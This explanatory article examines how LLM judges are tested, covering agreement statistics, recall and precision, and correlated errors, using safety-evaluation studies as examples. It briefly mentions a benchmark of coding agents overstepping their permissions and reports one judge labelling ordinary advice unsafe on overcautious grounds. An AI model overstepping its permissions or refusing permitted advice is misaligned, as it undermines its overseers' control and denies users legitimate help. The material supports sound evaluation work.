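# Testing the robustness of LLM judges: agreement, consistency, diagnostic recall and safety detection

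## What LLM judges do and how they are tested

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that grades the output of another AI system. It receives a text, such as a summary of a patient's record or a chatbot's reply to a user, along with instructions about what to look for, and returns a verdict. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, defines it as using LLMs instead of people as graders. Developers rely on these verdicts to compare models. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) adds that LLM judges are also used to improve a model during its training and to label or generate data.

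Much of what language models write, such as a discharge summary, has no single correct version. A program therefore cannot grade it by matching words, and experts are slow and expensive. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in medicine, cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which a judge took 22 seconds to evaluate a summary of a patient's record, while physicians took about ten minutes. It also cites a study by Chung and colleagues in which three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements from hospital narratives, or about seven minutes per statement.

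An LLM judge that takes 22 seconds is worth using only if its verdicts are good, and checking them takes some of the expert time the judge was meant to save. Much of the debate over how to test judges is about how much of that expert time can be avoided.

### Forms of judging

An LLM judge can score a single answer, for example from 1 to 5 for completeness, or choose between two answers to the same question, sometimes with the option of a tie. Researchers call the first format "pointwise" and the second "pairwise". Chehbouni and colleagues also list a "listwise" format, in which the judge handles several answers at once. A judge can also assign a label, such as correct or incorrect, safe or unsafe.

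Whether a judge compares two answers or scores each one affects the result. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models judged 29 tasks, 50 times by comparison and 50 times by score. They often picked a winner even though their own average scores for the two answers hardly differed. A forced choice produces a winner even when the answers are about equally good, so a lopsided win rate can overstate a small difference. Agreement between judges also depends on how ties are treated. In *MindTailor* (2026), which presents a system for emotional support, three judges compared the system's replies with those of rivals. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 66 to 76% of the items, and on 82 to 91% when items that either judge called a tie were excluded.

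Labels suit safety work, where someone has to decide whether to release a response. They are also the easiest form of output to test, because each label is either right or wrong. Setting a cut-off turns a score into a label, for example by counting anything below 3 as a failure.

Evaluators can also run several judges on the same items and combine their verdicts by vote or average. Such a panel, sometimes called a jury, is meant to reduce the influence of any one model's quirks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 134 studies combined judges this way. The evidence that panels help is mixed. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models matched human verdicts on trivia questions better than GPT-4 did alone (0.906 against 0.841 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance),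 for about a seventh of the price. But in Croxford's work on patient records, the best single judges beat the panels.

A tester decides whether a judge's verdict is right by comparing it with a reference label, the verdict that counts as correct for the purposes of the test. The label usually comes from experts or from an error that the tester has planted. Medicine has long used the same idea under the name "reference standard". The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and adds that the choice of method depends on opinion and practice within the field.

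LLM judges are mostly tested against labels that people settle by some form of voting. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, had at least two annotators label each of 300 answers as correct or not, with a third to settle disputes, and the judge matched the resulting labels 92.67% of the time. Some human references are more reliable than others. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings that nine people gave to responses correlated at 0.967 on average, where 1 would be perfect, so noise among the raters is unlikely to explain a large gap between their ratings and a judge's. Chung's clinicians, by contrast, reached only 66.6% agreement with one another on sentences that doctors had written.

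### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the reproducibility of verdicts, across repeated runs of one judge or across different judges. Validity is the degree to which the verdicts track the quality they are meant to measure. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how a measure can be reliable without being valid, using the example of a thermometer that always reads 37 degrees. Its readings are perfectly reliable and would agree completely with those of a second thermometer stuck at 37, but neither thermometer could detect a fever.

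Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Averaging over many runs reduces random error but not systematic error, so a judge that always overrates long answers will still overrate them on average.

Chen and colleagues quantify the distinction with two probabilities. S is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict, such as a change of formatting. R is the probability that the judge changes its verdict after an edit that does change the correct one. A judge that gives every item the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that flips its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. The researchers prove that every other combination is also possible by considering a judge that flips its verdict at random, with one probability for edits that change the correct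 verdict and another for edits that don't. These two probabilities can be set independently, so R can have any value from 0 to 1, however close S is to 1.

Chen and colleagues then measured S and R for seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example by extending a possible performance improvement from one river basin to all basins. Others hardened it, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided whether each edit changed the correct verdict. With cut-offs that kept S at 0.90 or above, the judges scored S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning that more than two-thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict did not. The judges also responded less to hardened claims than to widened ones, by 0.121. The test covers one narrow task, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge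 that a judge that responds little to a claim's strength may still work well where strength doesn't matter.

Reliability still matters, because a judge that calls the same response safe one day and unsafe the next is wrong on one of those days. But it is only a minimum requirement. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two judges that repeated their verdicts almost perfectly while strongly favouring the answer in one position.

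### Why agreement and consistency became the usual evidence

Many papers offer reliability in support of their judges, even though it is only a minimum requirement, largely because it costs little to test. Testing consistency means running the judge again, and testing inter-judge agreement means running a second judge. Neither requires an expert or a reference label, and both can cover thousands of items. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses such a test as the first phase of its procedure. This phase checks whether a judge's scores hold up when the prompt changes, "without requiring human reference", and only judges that pass are then compared with people. That order seems sensible, since there is no reason to pay for a human comparison when a judge has already failed, but passing the first phase is not a substitute for the second.

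*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions put to models that handle images, is a fairly typical case. To support its evaluation, the study had four judges grade the same 250 responses. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, was 0.867, above the conventional threshold of 0.80. But all four judges came from two companies, OpenAI and Google, so they may share blind spots. Four people then rated how appropriate one judge's verdicts were. This checks the verdicts against human opinion, but less strictly than having people grade the responses themselves before seeing any verdict.

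The FDA guidance explains why agreement without a reference standard does not establish accuracy: "Two tests could agree and both be wrong." The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science likewise puts validation ahead of agreement. It says evaluators "should" validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, and "may" also consider several judges and compute their agreement. In 2025, however, Chehbouni and colleagues found that existing work had concentrated on reliability and left validity relatively unexplored.

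### Recall, specificity and precision

Comparing a judge with experts can still mislead if the result is a single figure, because it combines minor and serious errors. In a study by Diekmann and colleagues, reported by Genovese and colleagues, five judges graded answers to patients' questions, with the median of three experts as the reference. The judges' average accuracy was 0.990 on grammar but 0.682 on missing content, although a missing warning matters much more to a patient than a misplaced comma. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which examines clinical notes, calls this weakness "omission blindness". *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar gap in safety labelling, where judges are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Judges can have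 these gaps even if they return the same verdicts every time.

Researchers therefore turn to downstream metrics, which measure results of the task the judge serves, such as how many unsafe responses it catches. Most of these metrics are calculated from one small table. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 50 are unsafe according to the reference labels. It flags 40 of the unsafe responses and 95 of the safe ones.

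| Reference label | Judge flags | Judge does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags (40 of 50, or 0.80). Specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge leaves unflagged (855 of 950, or 0.90). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe (40 of 135, or 0.30). Accuracy, or raw agreement with the reference labels, is the share of all verdicts that are correct (40 plus 855 out of 1,000, or 0.895).

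A judge that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.95, higher than that of the judge in the table, but a recall of 0. It would also pass any consistency test and agree perfectly with every other judge that never flags anything. Recall alone can be just as misleading, since a judge that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0. For this reason, the FDA guidance recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity together. It also notes that a test has no diagnostic value if it is positive equally often with and without the condition. The judge in the table flags 80% of unsafe responses and 10% of safe ones, so it has some diagnostic value.

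Unlike recall and specificity, precision depends on how common unsafe responses are. If the same judge receives 1,000 responses, 500 of them unsafe, and its recall and specificity stay the same, it flags 400 unsafe responses and 50 safe ones, and its precision rises to 0.89. Anyone who tests a judge on a set with many unsafe responses and then uses it where they are rare should expect a much larger share of its flags to be false alarms.

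A judge can agree with a human less often than passing every run would, and this has happened in practice. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of AI agents that work with images and software tools, uses one judge to look for failures on the user's side of a run. A human annotator found 10 such failures in 100 runs. The judge caught 4 of them and wrongly failed 17 of the 90 good runs, so it agreed with the annotator on 77 runs, while passing everything would have given 90. With only ten failures and one annotator, the estimate is rough, but it is not reassuring. Another judge checks the agent's own work, which had 56 failures in 100 runs. It caught 54 of them, and its 86% agreement is far better evidence of skill because giving every run the same verdict would have reached at most 56%.

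Accuracy also doesn't show whether a judge tends to miss violations or raise false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents that remember earlier sessions, the judge agreed with human labels on 95.5% of the agents' responses without memory. Its recall was 0.95 but its precision was only 0.69, so almost a third of its alarms were false. Three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* (2026), a test about human rights, instead missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For the model Fanar, the ratio of misses to false alarms was about fourteen to one under one set of instructions and twenty to one under another.

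Which error is worse depends on what the verdict is for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring, where one firm may care most about missing no strong candidate (recall) and another about filtering out weak ones (precision). In safety-critical medicine, Li and colleagues worry most about misses, because an unsafe output that the judge passes may never reach a human reviewer. In the table, a reviewer who reads only the flagged responses reads 135 instead of 1,000. Of those, 95 are safe and 40 are unsafe, so the reviewer never sees the other ten of the 50 unsafe responses.

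Li and colleagues list agreement between judges, consistency, diagnostic recall and safety detection as ways in which researchers examine a judge's reliability and robustness. They cite one study for this, by Stamatis and colleagues, on the safety of AI in mental health conversations. Agreement and consistency describe the verdicts alone, while safety detection compares them with reference labels. Diagnostic recall is the share of true diagnoses that a diagnostic system names, so it mainly measures that system. It also depends on the judge, which decides whether "heart attack" in the system's answer matches "myocardial infarction" in the patient's record. A judge that accepts such matches too readily raises the system's measured recall without any improvement in the system.

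## Measuring agreement between judges

Percent agreement, the simplest measure of inter-judge agreement, is the share of items on which two judges return the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the judges disagree about most of the cases that matter. Suppose two judges read the same 1,000 chatbot responses and each flags 50 as unsafe, with only 10 flags in common. Their percent agreement is 92%, even though they disagree on 80 of the 90 responses that at least one of them flagged.

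| | Judge B flags | Judge B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A flags | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Judge A does not flag | 40 | 910 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The two judges agree on 920 of the 1,000 responses (92%), but 910 of those are responses that neither judge flagged. Judges that flag so few responses would agree most of the time even if they flagged at random. When one judge flags a response, the other also flags it only one time in five.

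### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, discounts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if two judges assigned labels at random, each keeping its own label frequencies. In the example, each judge flags 5% of responses. By chance, both would flag a response with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would flag it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is the judges' improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement, which here is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095, or 0.16.

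Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it is no better than chance and negative when it is worse. The correction for chance is often large. On MT-Bench, a common set of test questions for chatbots, percent agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for all 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Yet Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. Caban picked the papers by hand, so the share may differ in the field as a whole.

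### Scores, missing verdicts and larger panels

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That suits labels such as safe and unsafe, but on a scale from 1 to 5 a judge that gives a 4 is closer to one that gives a 5 than to one that gives a 1. Weighted kappa takes the distance into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

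With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the distance between the two scores, so scores of 5 and 1 are penalized four times as much as scores of 5 and 4. Quadratic weights square the distance, which makes the penalty 16 times as large.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), but it works for any number of judges and handles missing verdicts. The user chooses how to measure disagreement. Any mismatch between labels counts fully, while a mismatch between scores counts more the further apart they are. Alpha also calculates chance disagreement differently, by pooling all the judges' verdicts and working out how often two drawn at random would differ.

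When two judges use the labels equally often, kappa and alpha are almost identical, and in the example above both are 0.16. They differ when one judge is much stricter than the other. Suppose judge A passes all 100 responses and judge B passes only 40. Their agreement is 40%, the same as expected by chance from each judge's label frequencies, so kappa is 0. Alpha is −0.42 because it counts the difference in strictness as disagreement.

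The table follows the advice in *Counting on Consensus* (Caban and James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for research on language. It includes Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to panels of more than two judges.

| Measure | Judges | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or the average over pairs | Labels |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two on every item | Unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | The same two on every item | Ordered scores |
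| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more, with the same number on every item | Unordered labels |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, with gaps allowed | Labels, ordered scores or measurements |

The choice of statistic can change how strong the agreement in a study looks. Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, had people and several models rate 70 summaries of staff survey comments on a three-point scale. The people and Claude 2.1 agreed 79% of the time. For the same ratings, kappa was 0.41, and alpha was 0.42 with the scores treated as plain labels and 0.60 with them treated as ordered.

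### Why correlation is not agreement

Researchers often report a correlation instead. Spearman's rho, the usual rank correlation, measures how closely two judges agree on the order of items. Suppose judge A scores five answers 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and judge B scores them 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. The order is the same, so rho is 1, although the judges never give an answer the same score. Kappa is −0.25, and quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for scores that are close, is 0.68. If a score below 3 counts as a failure, judge A fails one answer and judge B fails three.

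Linear correlation has the same weakness. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, had 54 models score 1,994 answers that three people had also scored. Of these models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of them also had a kappa with individual people that was close to or above the kappa among the people themselves. That count ranged from 18 to 33 when the researchers changed how close the kappa had to be. Still, some judges ranked answers much as people did but scored them differently.

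A rank correlation is the right measure when only the order matters, as when a developer wants to know which of several models is best. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, reports one for that purpose. It also reports the average distance between the judge's grades and the human grades, which would reveal a judge that is always too strict, and Cohen's kappa for the decision to pass or fail. Reporting all three seems sensible, since a judge could do well on one and badly on another.

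### When one label dominates

The same percent agreement can produce very different kappa values. If the two judges in the first example had each flagged 500 of the 1,000 responses and still disagreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.84 instead of 0.16. The difference is fair because the judges would then share 460 of their 500 flags, compared with 10 of 50 in the original example.

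Kappa is hard to interpret when only a handful of items carry the rarer label, because a single item can change it a lot. Suppose two judges each flag two of 1,000 responses. If they flag the same two, kappa is 1. If they share one flag, agreement is still 99.8% but kappa is 0.50. If they share none, agreement is 99.6% and kappa is slightly below 0.

This happens with careful human experts too. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two tax lawyers rated the form of 28 summaries of court decisions on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the same score to 78.6% of the summaries and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. One lawyer gave a 4 to four summaries, and the other gave a 4 to two different ones. All their other scores were 5s. The lawyers did not agree on which summaries were slightly flawed, but this is little evidence of whether they could tell a good summary from a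 bad one, because there were no bad ones.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this sensitivity. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with psychosis, uses kappa because one label was expected to dominate. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) drops kappa for the same reason. It reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. The last two stay high when one label dominates. For two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus 1, while AC1 uses a different formula from kappa's for chance agreement.

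These replacements can seriously overstate how well judges agree on which responses to flag. For the two judges at the start of this section, PABAK is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.91, which suggest excellent agreement, although the judges share only a fifth of their flags. When judges are meant to find unsafe responses, kappa, at 0.16 here, gives a better warning of this disagreement.

A low kappa can still be a real warning when label frequency helps explain it. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents overstep their permissions, compared LLM judges with human annotators. For one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, kappa ranged from 0.85 to −0.02 depending on the type of violation. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of some violations. This is arithmetically correct, but when a label is this rare, a kappa below 0 usually means that the judge and the humans never flagged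 the same item. In that case, high percent agreement is no evidence that the judge can find such violations.

Which statistics to report therefore depends on how many items receive each label. When both labels are common, percent agreement and kappa with a confidence interval are enough. When one label is rare but still has dozens of cases, as in the first example, the report should add the full table of counts, or at least the share of flags that the judges have in common. With only a few cases, the counts are more informative than any coefficient, and the remedy is to collect more items that deserve the rare label. If both judges give all items one and the same label, kappa is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

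Scores can have the same problem when nearly everything gets the top mark. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that answer questions about photographs of factory products, some of them defective. GPT-5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities. As a check, Gemini 3 Flash also scored all 7,380 answers from the best small model. Quadratic weighted kappa between the two judges was 0.90 for technical accuracy, 0.89 for relevance and 0.83 for comprehensiveness, but only 0.17 for style and clarity.

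The judges' average style scores were nevertheless within 0.1 of each other in every category of question. Arunan and colleagues explain that Gemini gave almost everything a 5, while GPT-5 occasionally gave a 4. This difference alone can make kappa low. Suppose that GPT-5 gave 100 out of 1,000 answers a 4, Gemini gave a 4 to only ten of those 100, and all other scores were 5. The judges would agree on 91% of the answers, but kappa would be 0.17. The low kappa for style may therefore reflect a difference in strictness more than disagreement about which answers are badly written. Either way, style scores that are almost always 5 do little to distinguish one answer from another.

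### Six judges on safety

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows how these problems combine in a safety evaluation. The National Research Council Canada carried out the study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, using 356 prompts. Three hundred asked for advice in regulated fields or for automated decisions, such as whether a named person should get a credit card. The other 56 concerned more overt harms, including violence, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-Mini answered the prompts, and Google Translate translated the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

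Six judges then answered yes or no to six questions about each response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural cues well. The judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Mini, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-A. The study had no reference labels, so it measures only agreement. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the six languages.

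| Criterion | Advice and decisions: percent agreement | Advice and decisions: alpha | Overt harms: percent agreement | Overt harms: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.2 to 99.8 | 0.05 to 0.60 | 95 to 97 | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Safety | 74 to 79 | −0.04 to −0.01 | 90 to 92 | 0.42 to 0.61 |
| Helpfulness | 87 to 93 | 0.19 to 0.37 | 84 to 90 | 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Explanation | 77 to 84 | 0.54 to 0.67 | 76 to 83 | 0.52 to 0.65 |
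| Warnings | 81 to 84 | 0.13 to 0.19 | 78 to 85 | 0.46 to 0.65 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85 to 94 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 54 to 61 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

The published figures for French and Farsi are identical throughout the advice and decisions columns. This is probably a copying error, so those columns may contain data for only five languages.

The clearest failure was in judging safety on advice and decisions, where the judges' agreement was no better than chance in any language. Most of the disagreement came from one judge, Claude Haiku, which called most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. It agreed with the other judges only 45% of the time on average, while the study's pairwise figures imply that the other five agreed with one another about 93% of the time. The judges' instructions had listed advice in regulated fields among the things that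 can be unsafe, so Claude Haiku's reading is at least defensible. The judges seem to have applied different definitions of safety, and a more precise instruction might have helped more than a better judge.

The judges also failed to agree reliably on cultural sensitivity. On overt harms, they agreed on 54 to 61% of verdicts, not far above the 50% expected from coin flips, so a dominant label cannot explain the low alpha. The question was vague, and Gemini's explanations show that it sometimes checked only whether cultural details were present and sometimes checked for stereotypes.

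For refusal on advice and decisions, alpha was 0.05 in Telugu and 0.60 in Arabic, but percent agreement was above 99% in both. GPT-4o-Mini hardly ever refused these requests, so a few verdicts could produce the whole gap in alpha. The gap therefore does not show that the judges understand refusals better in Arabic. The judges disagreed much more often about whether a response explained its decision, but alpha was higher for that question because both labels were common.

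The study also compared each judge's verdicts on the same responses across the six languages. For refusals on overt harms, every judge had an alpha of at least 0.86. For safety on advice and decisions, alpha was 0.58 for Claude Haiku, 0.09 for Command-A, and undefined for GPT-4o-Mini, which gave every response the same label. Percent agreement reverses the order, with 80% for Claude Haiku, 99% for Command-A and 100% for GPT-4o-Mini. Claude Haiku changed its verdict most often, but it was also the only one of the three that made much use of both labels.

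Some changes in verdict were plainly errors. For example, Gemini judged a one-sentence prediction of a woman's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation. It called the Hindi version unsafe because it gave no explanation or disclaimer, but the English version had neither.

In a further test, GPT-4o-Mini rewrote each English response on advice and decisions in ten ways, such as more formally or more cautiously. Alpha for a judge's agreement with itself ranged from 0.08 to 0.65 on safety and from 0.24 to 0.47 on explanation. The explanation figures may understate the judges' consistency, because one rewrite cut the response to one or two sentences, which could remove the explanation and make a different verdict correct.

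### Cut-offs such as "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words. The most popular scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, calls values from 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". Caban points out that the scale comes from behavioural science with human raters and has no special authority for AI. Papers also use these words inconsistently. *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of legal writing, describes a kappa of 0.452 between its judge and legal experts as "substantial", while the psychosis study calls one judge's kappa of 0.56 "moderate".

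The main problem is that kappa depends on the items as well as the judges, and consistent wording would not solve this. If two judges each label 95% of unsafe responses and 95% of safe responses correctly, and their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of responses regardless of how many are unsafe. But kappa is 0.81 ("almost perfect") if half the responses are unsafe, 0.45 ("moderate") if 5% are, and 0.14 (below "fair") if 1% are. The judges are equally accurate in all three cases, yet they could pass a kappa cut-off on a balanced test set and fail it on realistic traffic, where few responses are unsafe.

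Agreement also depends on the task. In *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for language models in German public administration, three judges assessed factual correctness. Alpha was 0.68 for answers to questions, just above the conventional minimum of 0.67, but 0.55 for summaries. Different weights or a different coefficient can also put the same ratings on the other side of a threshold, as the figures from Bedemariam and colleagues show.

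Labels such as "moderate" mean even less when the sample is small. The two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* preferred the same answer on 22 of 29 questions, with a kappa of 0.51. A rough 95% confidence interval for that kappa runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, which covers "fair", "moderate" and "substantial".

People who use judges have to decide when agreement is good enough. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), a proposal for tracking the risks of AI systems, sets a minimum weighted kappa of 0.61 between a judge and experts, the bottom of the range usually labelled "substantial". It argues that with lower agreement, there would be so many wrong flags that experts would stop trusting the system. But the number of wrong flags depends on how common each label is, which kappa alone does not show. Caban proposes minimums that rise with the stakes, from an alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.70 for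 safety scoring and 0.80 for decisions about deployment. This is an improvement, but these thresholds also don't account for how common each label is.

Comparing judges' agreement with human agreement on the same items is more informative. Han and colleagues compared their judges with human annotators, who reached a kappa of 0.801 with one another on the same answers, so label frequency and difficulty affected both figures. Such comparisons should also cover each criterion separately. In the psychosis study, the average kappa between judges and the human consensus was 0.66, which counts as "substantial" agreement, but the values for single judges on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

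## When agreement between judges is evidence that they are right

Agreement between judges is evidence that they are right when each judge is right more often than chance and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. A verdict shared by two such judges is more likely to be right than the verdict of either judge alone. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet proved a related result about juries, that under the same conditions the probability of a majority vote being right approaches 1 as the jury grows.

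Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes/no items correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of items, and an agreed verdict is right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every item, and an agreed verdict is right 80% of the time, the same as one judge's verdict alone.

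Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. If p₁ and p₂ are the judges' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for errors of any kind. For the two judges above, it gives 0.04 + 0.16ρ, which yields the following figures.

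| Correlation between errors | Items on which the judges agree | Agreed verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 94% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 86% |
| 1 | 100% | 80% |

If accuracy stays the same, an agreed verdict is less likely to be right when judges agree more often. But agreement also rises when judges become more accurate, and we can't tell from the agreement rate alone which has happened. Two judges that are each 91% accurate and make independent errors would also agree on 84% of items, but their agreed verdicts would be right 99% of the time instead of 86%.

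Judges must also beat chance on the kind of item being judged, which high average accuracy does not guarantee. Suppose 80% of items are easy and each judge gets 95% of them right, while 20% are hard and each judge gets only 20% of them right. Overall accuracy is 80%. On the hard items, even if the judges' errors are independent, they agree 68% of the time and 94% of their agreed verdicts are wrong, the reverse of the first example. Someone who knew only the average accuracy would wrongly take that agreement as evidence that the verdicts were right.

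### How far models share errors

Language models do not make errors independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are probably tempting to any reader, so the overlap need not reflect a flaw the models inherited from common training data. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies, so choosing more accurate judges may not make their errors more independent.

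Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer served as the reference label. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges:

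effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges provide 2.2 effective votes. With the same average correlation, a panel of any size would provide at most 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46, making them slightly less independent.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and they were right on 90.9% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99%. The sample deliberately included sentences that people read differently, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible. But ambiguity is not the whole explanation, because the panel had only 2.7 effective votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

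Judges with quite different designs can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They selected 84 ratings on which one decision model, Jev, was wrong but especially confident. The LLM judges repeated its wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

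Not all of these were clear mistakes. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident errors were on ones the raters disagreed about. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions. In that case, the judges agreed because they had the same incomplete instructions, and adding another judge with those instructions would not have helped.

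High agreement between judges should arouse suspicion when people find the task difficult. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. Two human raters reached a kappa of just under 0.6 with each other before they settled their differences. Kappa between each model and the human consensus was similar, at 0.52 to 0.60, but kappa between the models was 0.76 to 0.78, which suggests that they shared a bias.

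### Four judges on harmful responses

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined shared errors among judges that detect harmful responses. Four models responded to requests for 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, often under attacks meant to defeat their safeguards. The researchers and hired annotators labelled 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and a classifier from HarmBench, the test set that supplied the requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges often did little better than chance.

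The study then asked whether agreement could at least show which verdicts to trust. It defines a concordance score, which is one minus the binary entropy of the votes. If p is the share of judges that call a response harmful, then

concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, a unanimous vote has a concordance score of 1, a 3–1 split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0. The study averaged this score over the responses for each behaviour and compared the average with the judges' accuracy. High concordance did not reliably go with high accuracy. For several behaviours, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently contradicted the human labels.

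Like percent agreement, concordance does not correct for chance. If four judges each flagged a random 95% of responses, their average concordance would be 0.85.

A leave-one-out test gives more direct evidence of shared errors. For each judge, the study selected the responses that the other three had all misjudged. If errors were independent, the remaining judge's accuracy would be about the same on these responses as on the rest. Instead, one judge's accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.17, another's from 0.59 to 0.30 and a third's from 0.51 to 0.23. When three judges were wrong, the fourth usually agreed with them. A shared tendency to favour one label or difficulty with the same responses could explain part of this, but a majority vote cannot correct either.

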